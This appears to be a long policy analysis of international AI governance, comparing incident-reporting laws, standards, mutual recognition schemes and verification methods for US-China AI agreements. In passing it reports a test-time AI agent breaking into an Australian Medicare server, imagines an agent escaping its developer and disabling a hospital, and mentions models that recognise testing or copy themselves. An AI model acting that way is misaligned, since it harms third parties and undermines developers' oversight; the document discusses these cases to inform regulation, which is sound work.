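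The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines, because a breach like this one probably falls outside most of those definitions. Nobody stole the model's parameters, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below California's catastrophic threshold. The remaining category in California's law covers a model that deceives its own developer, but this agent attacked someone else's server. New York copied California's definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

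The EU's code fits the incident best, since it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It may not apply, however, because the breach turned up in a review of test and training runs, which the AI Act's research exemption may cover, and because the harm occurred outside the EU.

South Korea's draft would require a report if an AI failure harmed someone's life, bodily safety or fundamental rights, or seriously endangered the public. A breach that exposed no personal records might not qualify. BSA objects that these constitutional rights also include property, reputation and freedom of occupation, so companies can't tell a reportable incident from an ordinary error. It proposes limiting reports to death, serious injury and major property damage. This limit would be clearer, but it would also exclude a repeat of the Medicare breach.

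China's fastest deadline comes from the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Most operators have four hours to report an incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one. The rules are aimed at the operator of the network where the incident happens. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital would clearly have to report it, but it is much less clear that the developer would have to report a break-in at a server in Canberra.

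The rules would agree more closely on a worse incident. Suppose the agent had escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient had died. California's law would require a report within 15 days and New York's within 72 hours. The EU's code would allow ten days for the death and two for any serious disruption of critical infrastructure, though the same doubts about research and location would apply. South Korea's draft would allow 24 hours if the Act applied to the model.

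Even then, none of the five would require the company to tell Australia. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York require the developer to inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The wording doesn't exclude a foreign authority, but a company could comply by informing an American one.

Regulators have some freedom to share incident reports. California's law allows officials to send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That could include an Australian ministry, so New York might be able to warn another country without a treaty or a new law. Australia is considering its own law for 2027. The incident channel planned between the United States and China would not help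 Australia.

The penalties also give companies a much stronger incentive to report in some jurisdictions than in others. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in turnover can be fined up to $300 million for breaching its duties, about 15,000 times the highest Korean fine. In California and New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses mention only large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would break the law if it failed to report an incident, but would face no fine under these clauses.

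### What one document could satisfy

Many of the differences only affect paperwork. California and New York ask for the same four things in an incident report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could put all four in the first report that South Korea's draft requires within 24 hours.

The later reports overlap too. South Korea wants the cause, the scale of the damage, the remedies and a plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days of the first report. The EU's code calls for a root cause analysis, the chain of events and corrective measures, with updates at least every four weeks and a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company could keep one file and send each regulator the current version when a report is due. BSA points out that a company may not find the cause within 15 days, so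 it would sometimes have to tell South Korea that the investigation was still open.

A company could also write one safety framework for several regimes, provided it covers the EU's wider list of risks and includes the detail New York requires. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared require security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, in addition to the assessment and publication duties they share. The company would give the AI Office the full text, publish a redacted version for California and New York, and could reuse much of the analysis in its submission to South Korea.

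This has a legal drawback. California can enforce what a large developer publishes, so a company that adds its European commitments on manipulation to the Californian document may give the state's attorney general more promises to enforce. Its lawyers might therefore prefer two documents, even though one would be enough.

Some duties require separate work and add cost but do not conflict with the other rules, so a company can still obey all five regimes. For example, New York requires large developers to register and list their main owners, and China's filing requires its own content tests.

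Published comparisons are useful here but need checking. BSA compares South Korea's deadlines with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring. The code's rules for general-purpose models are a closer match. BSA also quotes the definition of a critical safety incident from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which includes theft of a model's parameters that causes only property damage. The definition that governs reports to the state requires death or bodily injury. A comparison based on BSA's quotation would therefore wrongly list thefts that cause only property damage as incidents companies must report to California.

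### Where the rules conflict

A company can mostly avoid conflicts over **content rules**, although these look like the most obvious ones. China requires a public chatbot to give acceptable answers about its political system, and none of the other four regimes requires different answers. China's rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can offer another version elsewhere. Offering two versions would require more testing, because retraining a model on political answers can change its other behavior, and safety results for one version would not automatically hold for the other.

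**Secrecy** is harder to work around. The Commission can order a company to give Commission experts access to a model. If the United States had a ban in force at the time like the one in June, which kept foreign citizens from two Anthropic models, the company could not obey both governments. Taking the model off the European market would not necessarily end an investigation into the period when it was on sale.

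Sharing documents with regulators causes less trouble than giving them access to the model. The EU's code accepts redactions required by the national security laws of a company's home country. California allows redactions for US national security, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. No comparable exception covers cases where a European regulator needs to run the model.

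**Data that may not leave the country** creates the clearest conflict. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a Chinese developer sold a model in Europe and the AI Office demanded test logs stored in Beijing, the AI Office might well count as such a body. The company would then need China's permission to comply with EU law, and if China refused, the company could face a European fine.

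A Chinese rule from 2021 goes further on software flaws by forbidding anyone to share an undisclosed flaw in a network product with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. OpenAI told Australian officials by email that its agent had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. If a Chinese developer's agent had broken in through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the developer could have warned the software's maker but might have broken Chinese law by explaining the flaw to the Australian government.

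## Proposals for recognizing one another's rules, 2023 to 2026

Only a change in the law could settle a conflict like the one over software flaws. Most differences between the regimes are milder, and governments have several tools for linking rules that stay different. The weakest is a crosswalk, which matches the terms of one framework to those of another. Technical standards and agreements to accept each other's tests go further, and the most ambitious proposal would have an international body certify whole countries. Whether the United States and China could use a given tool depends largely on how much trust, shared testing and access to secrets it requires.

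### Crosswalks

The American document in most AI crosswalks is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST issued in January 2023. Singapore has a testing framework called AI Verify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the first crosswalk between them as a guide to how adopting one can help meet the criteria of the other. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, says the exercise achieved interoperability. That description is generous, because the table from NIST (2023) matches only broad groups of requirements, and it sets one American requirement about risk culture against all nine of Singapore's headings on fairness.

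A second crosswalk with Singapore, from NIST (2025), is much more detailed and matches more than 200 suggested actions for generative AI to entries in AI Verify. But 19 of those actions match the same entry on accountability, so a company that satisfies the entry can't assume it has done all 19.

Several of these tables include Govern 1.7 of the American framework, which requires procedures for retiring AI systems safely and without adding to risk. This wording follows NIST's in a crosswalk with an international standard.

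| Document | Closest match to Govern 1.7 | Subject of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify | Accountability 9.4.1 and Security 5.14.1 | The crosswalk lists only the numbers |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Two items in the appendix for business users | Informing stakeholders after a system's use ends |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | B.6.2.6 | Operating and monitoring an AI system |

The Japanese text is a weaker match than it appears. A company could follow the text's suggestion to tell customers that it has retired a model, but still leave the parameters on a poorly protected server. For a frontier model, that would be a serious lapse, because thieves could steal and use the model.

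NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the American and Japanese documents on 39 topics. It notes no differences on 33 of them, but warns that some may still exist. On adversarial attack, one of the other six, it points out that both documents mention the danger but only the American framework suggests having testers attack the system.

A crosswalk between American and Chinese documents would be easy to start. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Microsoft and others, but none covers a Chinese framework. The entry rules would allow one, since they mainly require that the matches be accurate and the other document be free to read online. NIST also states that listing a crosswalk does not mean endorsing the other document, which would make a Chinese entry easier to defend in Washington. A university could write the crosswalk without asking either government.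 Even with a crosswalk, a company would still have to comply with both sets of rules.

### International standards

American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in SC 42, a committee that two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, set up in 2017. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) calls SC 42 the main body for AI standardization. National standards bodies hold the votes, and the American and Chinese bodies are both full members.

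The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks, how staff assess them and what records they keep. An auditor checks the company and issues a certificate. A national accreditation body checks the auditor, and accreditation bodies in different countries accept each other's work under international arrangements. The World Internet Conference counts membership of these arrangements as one sign that a country can cooperate on AI across borders.

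Faveri and colleagues propose using certification to connect different AI rules. One advantage is that the network of auditors already exists and includes both China and the United States. The process would still be slow, since their roadmap for governments reaches cross-border integration only in its fourth and fifth years.

The certificate also covers less than a regulator of frontier models needs. It shows that a company has a process for assessing risk, but two certified companies could follow their processes correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to release the same model.

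*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) proposes a series of talks between the two countries on technical standards, through ISO or a new forum. The talks would deal largely with the safety of commercial products and leave out national security. This limit would help them survive, but it would probably also exclude cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that most rules for frontier AI cover. Many people could take part in the talks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries.

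### European standards and their delays

A standard has more force when a law refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its compliance has to prove that the company does not comply. According to the European Commission, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

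The Commission first asked for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) attributes the difficulty to technical complexity, the need for consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European standards organizations in charge then decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation and leaving any comments for the next version.

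The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). By then the EU had postponed most of the rules the standard was meant to support. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) criticized the lack of openness in the process. The criticisms about delay and openness are both fair, but consulting more people would add to the delay.

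EN 18286 exists because the European Commission found that the goals and definitions of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match those of the EU AI Act, and would not rely on it. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has to do further work to meet the European requirements.

These standards also cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not frontier models. The code of practice for frontier models gives no presumption of conformity, and a future standard might arrive too late to be useful. In October the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The size of task an AI agent can handle would double seven to twelve times in four years at the pace the UN's scientific panel reported.

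*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The templates are made of modules that a developer can switch on or off for each jurisdiction. A developer might send a section on cyberattacks to both Brussels and Sacramento, but one on manipulation only to Brussels. The paper acknowledges that regulators ask for different kinds of evidence, and that nobody has standardized adversarial testing well enough for others to repeat it. The templates would save a company work, but they would not give one regulator a reason to trust another's evidence.

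### Accepting each other's tests

The EU and the United States signed a general mutual recognition agreement in 1998. It covers six product areas, including telecommunications equipment, medical devices and medicines, and each side kept its own rules. Under the telecommunications part, a laboratory in Germany can test a German product against American requirements, and American authorities accept the result.

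This worked for telecommunications but failed for electrical safety, largely because the American workplace regulator insisted on approving European laboratories itself. Under the part on medicines, each side was supposed to start relying on the other's factory inspections after three years. They began to do so in November 2017, and the American regulator finished approving the inspectors of every EU country in July 2019. The process took two decades even though the two sides were allies with experienced inspectors and well-understood products.

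Aviation is a more encouraging precedent for rivals. A country certifies the aircraft on its register, and other countries accept the certificate if the requirements behind it meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that China's aviation law accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences on this condition, which means China can recognize American certificates and licences without approving of American policy.

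A country can also withdraw its recognition of another's approvals. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but China waited until December 2021. Any AI arrangement would probably need a similar right to withdraw.

The first two transatlantic data agreements failed for a different reason. EU law lets companies send personal data to a country whose protection the Commission has found essentially equivalent to Europe's. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first such arrangement with the United States, Safe Harbor, in October 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. The court objected mainly that American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and that Europeans could not properly challenge this in court. Thousands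 of companies immediately lost their legal basis for transfers. A third arrangement survived its first court challenge in September 2025, but it relies on an executive order that a president could revoke.

The two governments had agreed in each case, but the judges looked at the underlying law. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If the Commission accepted the White House's voluntary tests in place of the AI Act's duties, a court might question whether an unpublished, nonbinding framework could offer the same protection. California's clause on federal incident rules is sturdier because the state must withdraw recognition if the federal standard becomes too weak.

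### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each government to regulate its own companies. It would write minimum standards, then check whether a country had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries.

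The proposal borrows from three existing systems:

| Organization | What it examines | What a failing country risks |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | A country's oversight of aviation | Other countries can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | A country's compliance with shipping standards | Foreign ports can refuse or detain its ships |
| Financial Action Task Force | Laws against money laundering, and whether they work in practice | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |

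In the first two systems, the international body has little power to punish anyone. It publishes its findings, and countries with large markets act on them. The stronger version of the AI proposal would make the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments normally have to agree to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the job to others. Under this version, punishment would be automatic unless they agreed to prevent it. The drawback is that if one large market left, it could set off a chain of departures.

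In the paper's example of a national system that might pass, three groups need licences: developers of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. It would have covered DeepSeek's V3, which the EU's presumption does not cover.

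The United States has no federal licensing, and China does not review models kept for internal use, so neither would pass such a test today. The organization would either start without the two most important countries or set its standards low enough to admit them.

Trade bans would also be much harder to apply to the United States and China than to a small country with unsafe airlines. Programmers and designers use AI to make a huge range of goods, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped write the software in a washing machine. A country that tried to exclude everything American or Chinese models had touched would severely damage its own economy. The authors expect strong pressure to join if most large markets take part, which is plausible for all countries except those with the largest markets.

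The proposal does better at protecting secrets, because national regulators would inspect companies in their own countries and foreign inspectors would not need to see the most advanced models. Some secrets might still leak while standards are being written. For example, officials cannot set a sensible compute threshold without knowing how efficient the latest training methods are. The proposal suggests confidential briefings for a few senior staff, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arranged for intelligence about nuclear programmes. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why, though other members might then ignore it.

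### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible international bodies by the work they would do. The last column compares this scheme with what exists in late 2026.

| Proposed institution | Main work | Model | Closest body in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | Climate change panel (IPCC) | UN scientific panel |
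| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor | ICAO, IAEA | None; the Network agrees only on test methods |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Widen access to advanced AI | Vaccine alliance Gavi | WAICO, once it legally exists |
| AI Safety Project | Joint safety research with shared computing | Physics laboratory CERN | None |

Governments have started with the two institutions that require the least of frontier developers. The standard-setting organization that would connect national rules is not one of them. Ho and colleagues warn that such an organization could struggle to keep up with the technology and to persuade states to join. They suggest that small groups of leading or like-minded states might have to deal with urgent risks first.

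Scientists in a joint research project would need deep access to the best models, which companies guard closely and the US government now treats as a security matter. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the dangerous models. This is probably the hardest of the four proposals for the United States and China to accept, even though the research would benefit both.

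*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building institutions in sequence, starting with national regulation. Officials would run tests at home, find where their methods differ, and harmonize them through the testing institutes, using secure systems to exchange results. The Network's exercises have since borne out the idea that differences emerge only in practice. But the plan also includes an American-led partnership of allies, which would presumably exclude China, as the Network does.

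### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the question using the history of trade and environmental treaties. A central body has more political weight and is cheaper to take part in, which matters to a small country that can't send experts to ten meetings. It can also prevent rules from working against each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of certain replacement gases for decades, while climate policy was trying to reduce them because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

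However, central bodies are slow to build. Nineteen countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months in 1947, but the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 countries, took 91 months. A central body can also fail all at once, and a weak one may block better efforts. Central bodies must also choose between strict rules that few states accept and loose rules that many accept. The Paris climate agreement had few binding duties, partly so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but a later president withdrew.

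"Forum shopping", where a state chooses whichever body suits it, lets willing states get round a deadlock, but it also lets powerful ones choose a body that will impose no demands on them. The authors expected fragmentation to continue and recommended monitoring whether the bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to.

Six years later, outright contradictions are few, apart from secrecy and data laws. There is some coordination, such as the Network's guide to automated testing. The gaps are the most serious problem. Nobody has created a general duty to warn a foreign country after an AI incident, although the Medicare breach showed the need for one. A central organization or a short agreement on incident reports could fill that gap, and governments could conclude the agreement much sooner.

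### What each tool would ask of the United States and China

| Tool | Trust between the two governments | Shared tests | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | None | No | None |
| Management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Some, in each other's auditors | No | Little; a local auditor sees the records |
| Accepting test results | A great deal | Yes | Often, including test questions |
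| Certifying states | Moderate, in the organization and each other's regulators | Common minimum standards | Some, in writing the standards |
| Joint safety research | A great deal | Probably | Yes, including models |

An agreement between the United States and China to accept each other's test results would fail at the first practical step, which is sharing the tests. For a laboratory in Shanghai to check a Chinese model against the White House's threshold for cyber abilities, the US government would have to give it a classified test. The Chinese government would have less to keep secret, but its chatbot tests measure little that American officials worry about.

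A standard for incident reports would be a better first project. SC 42 would be a reasonable place to write it because the committee, unlike the G7's reporting form, is open to both countries. The standard could fix the order and meaning of a few entries, including one for whether the developer has regained control. Each government would still decide which incidents to report and to whom. The two governments could use the same format for messages over the planned incident channel, where an official reading a translation at night would need to know exactly what each entry meant.

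## Proposals for agreements that rivals could check, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China could adopt a shared format for incident reports with little risk, but an agreement to hold back dangerous models would be much riskier, because a government that kept it while the other cheated could fall behind in a technology both consider vital. Researchers have therefore looked for agreements that would let each side check for itself whether the other was complying.

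### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

A simple game shows how good the checking has to be. Two countries each choose either to restrain their most dangerous AI work or to race. The invented numbers below show how much the first country values each outcome.

| First country's choice | Second country restrains itself | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

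The first country does better by racing whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the second races. The second country faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3.

Now suppose both agree to restrain themselves, and inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p. The other country then starts racing again, so the cheat ends up with 1 instead of 4. The average payoff from cheating is:

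4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

Restraint is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3p on average, where p is the chance that inspectors detect a violation. The agreement therefore holds when p exceeds 1/3. If inspectors miss half of all violations, for example, cheating is worth only 2.5 and the agreement still holds.

This assumes that the two countries value the outcomes equally, decide only once, and care about the average result more than the worst one. It also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. The required p also depends heavily on the value of cheating while the other country complies. If officials believe that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability will dominate the other, that outcome might be worth 10 to them, and p would have to exceed 7/9.

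Catching a cheat "in time" is also hard. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines an early warning as one that comes before the cheat has gained any meaningful advantage. In the game, a later discovery counts as a miss, however certain it is.

Suppose both governments fear the technology itself, and believe that racing by either country creates a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 2 points. Mutual restraint still gives each country 3 points, but cheating alone now gives only 2, so neither would cheat on a partner that kept its word, even without inspectors. A country that expected the other to race would still race, because losing 1 point is better than losing 2. With these numbers, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Inspectors would then mainly reassure both sides.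 But each government has to fear its own AI as well as its rival's, because a government that thinks only the other side's engineers are careless has an extra reason to race.

### Checking in layers

Most proposals concentrate on computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task in two: confirming that a country uses its declared data centers as it claims, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. A country that cheats will exploit whichever check is weaker, so even perfect records from declared data centers are of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

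Electricity use is one of the easier things to measure. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run at the limit would take about 57 million chip-hours at the H100 speed used in an example in the European Commission's guidelines, such as 30,000 chips running for 79 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 21 megawatts, as much as a small town. A meter could detect that, but it couldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

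Other methods could fill that gap. A network tap would copy the data that passes between chips, and a trusted computer would compare it with the work the country had declared. Inspectors could also repeat samples of the declared work on a small computer that both sides guard. If the results match and the declared work accounts for the electricity used, the country could have done little secret training.

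Built-in logging functions would give the most complete record of what the chips run. But each country would have to trust that the chips' designer had not hidden a way around the log, and owners might have to replace older chips.

| Method | Readiness | What the checker would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from chips | Needs substantial research and new hardware | What each chip ran | Suppliers could hide a way around the log |
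| Network taps | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Taps could leak models or data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Meters exist; linking readings to AI work needs research | How much computing took place | Operators could mask the power use |
| Data center inspections | Possible once the host country agrees | Size and equipment of the site | Inspectors may also see security systems |
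| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Available now | What employees know and will tell | A small, loyal team could keep quiet |
| Intelligence and satellite images | In use now | Hidden sites, chip shipments, unusual payments | Governments may be unable to share the evidence |

Baker and colleagues conclude that cheats could probably get around the chip records, taps and sensors until research advances much further. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Governments can therefore either let foreign inspectors into their data centers soon or wait for devices that reveal less.

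The verification methods that work now depend heavily on people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case against Merrill Lynch in which three people received $83 million. An engineer on a secret Chinese government project probably could not expect similar treatment for talking to a foreign inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, in case a government blocks employees from making contact. Interviewing everyone would also make it harder to tell who had talked.

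There is a known way to evade every method. A country could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a lake, or build one inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. Combining methods makes detection more likely. Three independent methods that each had a 20% chance of catching a violation would together have a 49% chance, which is enough for the basic game but not for the one with the larger prize. Real methods would be less independent, because a government that hides a site from satellites will also choose its staff carefully. Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of p for AI, so any claim that verification is good enough, or hopeless, is partly a guess.

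### Research that rivals can share

American and Chinese scientists could develop these methods together, but safety research can help a rival. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it safer and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines four dangers of joint work: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, reveal secrets about other technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

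By these tests, verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the safest subjects. Proving how much computing a training run used does not improve the model, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner could use them to build its own models. Joint evaluations are also harder to share because tests for weapons abilities can reveal what a government knows about weapons.

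A partner in verification research could plant a hidden flaw in a jointly developed device and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk. The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

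Researchers from the United States and China have agreed on a long list of problems to work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Britain's testing institute and China's CAICT also took part, but no contributor is listed under CAISI or DeepSeek.

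The new version calls for devices that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing trade secrets. It also adds a section on helping society withstand attacks and accidents, because prevention has not kept up with them. Casper and colleagues compare cooperation on AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers.

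The consensus is good evidence that scientists in rival countries see many of the same problems, but weaker evidence that their governments will let them work together on solutions. It covers only technical research and does not commit any company to share results.

### Red lines, draft treaties and sabotage

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and on ways to enforce the limits. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of such an agreement, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Red lines were not an area of convergence at the UN Dialogue in July. Casper and colleagues still treat defining usable red lines for loss of control as a research problem.

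The most important rules are often the hardest to check. A rule that no AI may copy itself without permission is easy to understand, but inspectors would have to test models that can recognize when they are being tested. A limit on training compute is easier to check, but compute is a much weaker guide to what a model will do.

Most draft treaties focus on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted dangerous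 research and the scale of AI training, while people kept access to current, safe applications.

MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for licensing in Trager and colleagues' example. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a size that a university department could own. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects with thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on small users, so MIRI's lower threshold would require far more inspectors. MIRI's limits on research would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors can't detect ideas by their electricity use. MIRI acknowledges that its numbers "should still be treated only as guesses".

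A third proposal relies on threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from trying to gain dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim, first through espionage and cyberattacks and ultimately by striking data centers. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

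In the game, the threat of sabotage deters cheating by making it worse to be caught. If a cheat who is caught ends up with −1 instead of 1, the average payoff from cheating falls to 4 − 5p, and the chance of being caught, p, only has to exceed 1/5. Sabotage also has the advantage that neither country has to sign anything. But a false alarm becomes much more dangerous, because the response is an attack on a nuclear power, and neither side has a clear rule for when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. A cyberattack on a data center could also be mistaken for the work of an escaped AI agent, which is the kind of confusion the planned incident channel is meant to prevent. Sabotage is more plausible as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

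### What one company's delay achieves

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's parameters and better alignment of the model's behavior with its developers' intentions.

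The six-week delay gains little time for everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates a median gain of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The security work may still justify the delay, but a thief could steal a competitor's model instead.

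Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

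All these forecasts come from one group's model and are very uncertain, but in all of them the gains are far smaller than the time Amodei wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped for an extra year or two to improve alignment. In November he estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his figures, the United States could not safely gain the extra year or two alone unless its lead grew. Lifland thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower development, which makes an agreement with China even more important.

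### The American skeptics

The best American argument against an agreement is that American cheating would be easier to detect than Chinese cheating. Independent journalists, courts and talkative employees would make it hard for Washington to hide a training run, while Beijing controls its press and could threaten staff who spoke to inspectors. In the game, the probability of detection, p, might be 0.8 for American cheating and 0.2 for Chinese cheating, and only the United States would have a reason to comply. With a lead of less than a year, the United States could also lose its advantage before anyone found evidence of Chinese cheating.

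In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

Some Americans also doubt the companies' motives. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

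The difference in openness would weaken a treaty that relied on whistleblowers, but inspections, power meters and satellites depend much less on openness. The United States could also refuse any limit if it had no good way to detect violations, and start with a limit where a few months of cheating would gain little. Verification would make motives less important, because inspectors can check what a company does without knowing why.

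### The Chinese skeptics

Chinese critics see calls for restraint as a way to keep China in second place. Amodei's September essay, which called for slowing AI, helped their case because it also urged Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

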